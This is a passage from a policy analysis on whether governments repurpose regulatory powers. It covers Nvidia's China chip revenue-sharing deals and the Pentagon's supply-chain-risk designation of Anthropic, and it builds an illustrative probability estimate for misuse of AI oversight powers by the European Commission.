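American export controls are supposed to protect national security and serve foreign policy. In April 2025 the government barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It later lifted the ban, and Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

Nvidia later made a similar deal for a more powerful chip, the H200. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told members of Congress that Trump had asked for 50% of the proceeds, Huang had offered 15%, and they had settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

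This bargaining is good evidence of a new purpose, because a chip doesn't become less dangerous when its seller pays more. The government could defend the licences on security grounds by arguing that selling older chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but raising money would still be an additional purpose. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that the government was gambling with national security to raise money.

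The legal position is less clear. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes former officials who pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. But an official at the licensing agency said the licences did not mention the deal, so the government might argue that it charged no fee for them. According to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026), the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks said Nvidia's general counsel thought the H20 arrangement was illegal. Meeks also said Nvidia used a workaround for the H200, by which he may have meant a 25% tariff, imposed in January 2026, on certain advanced chips entering the United States.

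A coder should enter "repurposed" for the political baseline and "disputed" for the text, with a severity of 1. The sums may have been small, since *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. Severity would be higher if the chips turned out to help China's military, but that harm would come from the sales rather than the payments.

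The case also shows why courts may miss this kind of repurposing. Nvidia was well placed to sue, but it wanted the licences and had agreed to pay. Much of the scrutiny has come from Congress instead. In November 2026, senior Democrats on two committees opened an investigation, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon used two different laws when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about them.

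The contract dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude, which American defence agencies had used since 2024. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company.

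The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memo. It argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the armed forces would be relying on a system they could not see inside, controlled by a hostile company. It said the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms and criticised the Pentagon in the press.

One of the laws, section 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence, terrorists and other hostile elements. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the designation under this law was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism.

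The judge, Rita Lin, found little sign that officials feared sabotage. The Pentagon had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could get into Claude once the military installed it. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was essential and is hard to reconcile with calling its maker a danger. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. But section 3252 covers only national security systems and gave Hegseth no authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic in unrelated work.

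The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under this law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing security functions.

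The judges disagreed about whether the law requires bad intent. The majority read words such as "manipulate" as not implying malice, so it considered what Anthropic might do and disregarded why. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, concluded from the law's history and wording that Congress had meant deliberate subversion through deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could turn ordinary contract terms into security risks. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but its description of the disagreement is useful for coding the case. In effect, the majority used a broad baseline drawn from the law's text, while Henderson used a narrower one that reflected what Congress wanted to prevent.

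On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing.

| Power | New use | Repurposed by the text? | By the political baseline? | Years | Severity |
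|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, 1950 | Reports on AI training, 2023 | Disputed | Yes | 73 | 0 or 1 |
| Export licences, 2018 | Share of chip revenue, 2025 | Disputed | Yes | 7 | 1 |
| Section 3252, 2010 | Designation of Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Yes | 15 | 2 or 3 |
| Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 | Designation of Anthropic, 2026 | Disputed | Yes | 7 | 2 or 3 |

A severity of 2 reflects Anthropic's possible losses, which the company put at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A coder who gives more weight to Lin's finding that officials were punishing a critic could reasonably choose a 3. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act belongs under "threatened", with a note that the company did not give in.

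None of these laws created an AI oversight body. The designations in particular are better evidence for the risk without a new law, P(B | no A). Export licensing is the closest to an AI licensing system, because the government decides which advanced AI products a company may sell and to whom.

### An illustrative estimate for the European Commission

The following estimate is the probability that the Commission will use its power to restrict a model for a purpose other than safety, such as gaining leverage in a trade dispute or protecting a European competitor. It is an illustration, and its numbers are much too weak to quote as a measured rate.

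The tallies for identity and surveillance systems, security and financial powers, and health and safety powers cover 25 cases. By the political baseline, officials repurposed 15 of them (60%), counting disputed cases as not repurposed. Five of the 25 were vetoes, or powers to forbid or block something: emergency economic powers, asset freezing, entry bans, disease-control rules and flight restrictions. Officials repurposed four of these, and the case of disease-control rules is disputed.

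The table combines the rate of four in five with the overall rate of 60%, using three different weights. With a weight of 5, for example, the estimate is (4 + 5 × 0.6) / (5 + 5), or 70%. The last two columns correct for powers that caused scandals being more likely to enter such a list than powers that didn't.

| Prior weight | Pooled estimate | If repurposed powers are 6 times as likely to be listed | If they are 20 times as likely |
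|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | 70% | 28% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 23% | 8% |

The corrected range is 8% to 33%, and the assumed ratio affects it more than the pooling weight does.

These percentages cover the whole recorded life of each power, often several decades. Of the four vetoes that officials repurposed, only asset freezing is known to have changed purpose within ten years. If a quarter of the risk falls in the first decade, the ten-year risk is about 2% to 8%. The estimate from the Brennan Center's list of emergency powers is similar, at 3%, but the two estimates overlap because both include the emergency economic powers.

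The figure could be higher, because the other three vetoes changed purpose in 2014, 2020 and 2025, which may reflect recent politics more than the age of the powers. If so, a new veto could face most of its risk straight away, and the full 8% to 33% might apply to its first ten years. A reasonable range is therefore about 2% to 33%. One of the four repurposed vetoes scored 3 for severity, so the risk of a grave repurposing might be a quarter as high.

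This calculation leaves out the cases that concern AI. Adding the export licences and both supply-chain laws as three more repurposed vetoes would raise the ten-year estimate, at a weight of 5, from about 3–7% to about 7–16%. But those powers are on the list only because officials used them in a dispute about AI. Adding them without also finding the export and procurement powers that officials did not repurpose would worsen the selection bias.

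The same method gives a lower lifetime estimate for the Commission's power to demand information than for its vetoes. The other 20 cases include 19 powers to search, inspect or collect records, and officials repurposed ten of those, which gives 5% to 18% after pooling and correction. But six of the seven repurposings in the security and health tables happened within about five years, so the ten-year risk is roughly 5% to 15%. Unless recent politics explains the pattern for vetoes, the Commission is more likely to misuse its power to demand information than its veto in the first decade. The evidence is thin, because three of the six quick cases were pandemic check-in or contact-tracing systems.

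All five vetoes belonged to the American or British government. The Commission answers to different courts and to 27 member states, which might restrain it or give it more interests to serve. It can already pressure technology companies through competition law and its rules for online platforms. If half of the 2% to 33% risk would exist without the new power, that power adds between 1 and 17 percentage points.

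### Is AI too new to compare?

A critic could reject any comparison with past powers. No past regulator had authority over a technology that writes software, finds security flaws and does scientific research. A government that controls access to such systems has more to gain from misusing its power than one that controls radio licences. On this view, averaging over quarantine laws and flight restrictions understates the risk of repurposing.

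The novelty of a power makes an estimate of its risk less certain but doesn't by itself raise or lower the estimate. Suppose a researcher estimates a 10% risk of repurposing and treats the past cases as equivalent to 20 observations of the new kind of power. Her 95% range is about 1% to 26%. If she decides that AI is so different that the same cases should count as only four observations, the average stays at 10%, but the range widens to almost zero to 49%.

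To move the average as well, the critic has to name a relevant difference, and some differences may make repurposing more likely while others make it less likely. The Pentagon wanted Claude enough to consider compelling its supply, which supports the argument from value. Governments also buy AI systems, so an official may regulate a company while negotiating a contract with it. On the other hand, the largest AI companies can afford long court cases, journalists watch their dealings with governments closely, and a country that treats developers badly may lose them to another. Researchers could test some of these differences on older powers, for instance by checking whether officials repurposed powers more often when the government was also a major customer of the industry.

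The critic is partly right. A probability can't fall below zero, so most of the extra width in that example lies above 10%. Someone who must be confident that the risk is below 30% could accept the narrower range but not the wider one, even though both have the same average. That is a good reason to start an AI body with limited powers and an expiry date, and to collect data on how officials use those powers before deciding whether to renew them.
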